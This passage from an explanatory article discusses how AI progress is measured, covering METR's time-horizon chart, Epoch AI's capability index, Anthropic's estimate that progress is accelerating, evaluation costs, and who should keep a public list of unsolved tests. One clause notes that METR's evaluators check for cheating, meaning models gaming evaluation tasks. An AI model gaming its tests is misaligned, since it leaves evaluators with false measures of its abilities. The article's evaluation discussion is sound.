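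Equal steps on METR's chart may also not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post, argues that the uncertainty intervals are too wide to separate models released a year apart. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more capable. METR says the uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction. The chart is much better for showing a trend over years than for ranking models released in the same month.

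### Linking many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps measuring progress as individual tests saturate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the IRT curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items, so each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. If an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one, the scores of several models in between that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is. This puts the old and new models on the same scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

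ARC-AGI-1 has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so its scores rise more gradually with capability, and the same model should score 59%. As with single items, scores near the top give little information about capability. On ARC-AGI-1, a rise from 50% to 54% corresponds to less than 1 point of capability, while a rise from 95% to 99% corresponds to about 8, so a few errors in the answer key could greatly shift the capability estimate for a model scoring near the top.

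Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Saturated tests such as GSM8K and MMLU remain because they still help place older models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own figures for the other 14, which are mostly old benchmarks. It corrects for known errors by dividing a model's score by the share of sound questions. The old version of FrontierMath's first three tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a score of 40% counts as about 70%.

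The index can still run out of hard tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its corrected scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would get no estimate.

Evaluators can use a common scale to notice when progress speeds up. In simulations described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. The simulated data had a single, sudden speed-up, and a gradual one would probably take longer to detect.

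Anthropic built its own version of the ECI for its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines internal and external benchmarks, and a model doesn't need to take all of them. Anthropic then compares how fast its best models' scores rose before and after a chosen date. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

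thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports roughly this figure for the period since October 2025. The estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. METR's own estimate of the speed-up was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that Mythos was a single step and the pace had not otherwise changed. Marcus cites a chart by Naam in which Mythos is close to the trend on Epoch AI's index.

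A one-time jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart at first. If scores rise 10 points a year and one model lands 5 points above that trend, the half-year ending with that model will show a rise of 10 points, or 20 a year. Only later models can show whether the faster pace continued. The internal models that thezvi mentions are evidence for a real change of slope, but outsiders can't rerun those tests, and Anthropic has said it lacks enough hard benchmarks to be certain of its scores.

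### What replacement costs

Harder tests usually cost more to run. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in June, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task to test. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task on version 5 of the index. The fourfold rise can't be attributed to the tests alone, because the model had also changed. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, because people have to set up the model, repair broken tasks and look for cheating.

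Writing the tests also takes experts, and AI can't yet do this for them. In METR's November update, researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and judged none of them useful.

Changing the tests can break the record of progress. Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index re-scored only the newest models, so the index could no longer show progress since 2023. Globaia, a website that charts the AI race, switched to the ECI in November for that reason. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps the old and new scores in separate fields and marks a model "N/A" if it has no score on the new version. Artificial Analysis had delayed changes during a run of major launches to keep its index stable. It has since added a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart.

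Evaluators replacing a benchmark can avoid most of this by running the old and new tests on the same models before retiring the old one. In the LedgerCheck example, the time to do this was the September run, when all five leading models were available.

### Who should hold the list

Developers could run a list of unsolved tests earliest and most cheaply, because they have every snapshot before anyone else and don't pay retail prices. But they choose what to publish, and their own rules exempt most small updates.

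Independent groups can struggle to keep up with new models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and accepts computing credits, but no money, from the big AI companies whose models it helps to test. It warns that its page is not a complete record, and in May it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. More money would not fix this quickly, since Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite successful fundraising.

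Evaluators also depend on developers to keep private questions private, since testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the developer's computers. For open models, METR uses only hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. A list of unsolved tests would need the same promise from every developer whose models it covers.

It would probably be sensible to divide the work. An independent organisation that already collects scores, such as Epoch AI, could keep the public list, record when each test was last run, by whom and on which version, and mark missing results "not run". Developers could run every test on the list on each snapshot before release and hand over the full results. Outside testers would repeat a random sample, so that a developer who left out a pass would risk being caught. Government institutes could hold the tests of dangerous abilities, as the UK's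 AI Security Institute already does with its simulated networks, and publish only each test's state.

People outside the field should also be able to add tests to the list. Humphries's 50 documents showed that a model had passed a test that no developer's release table covered. A historian, a chess player or an accountant with 50 good questions could add a test in an afternoon if someone else agreed to run it.
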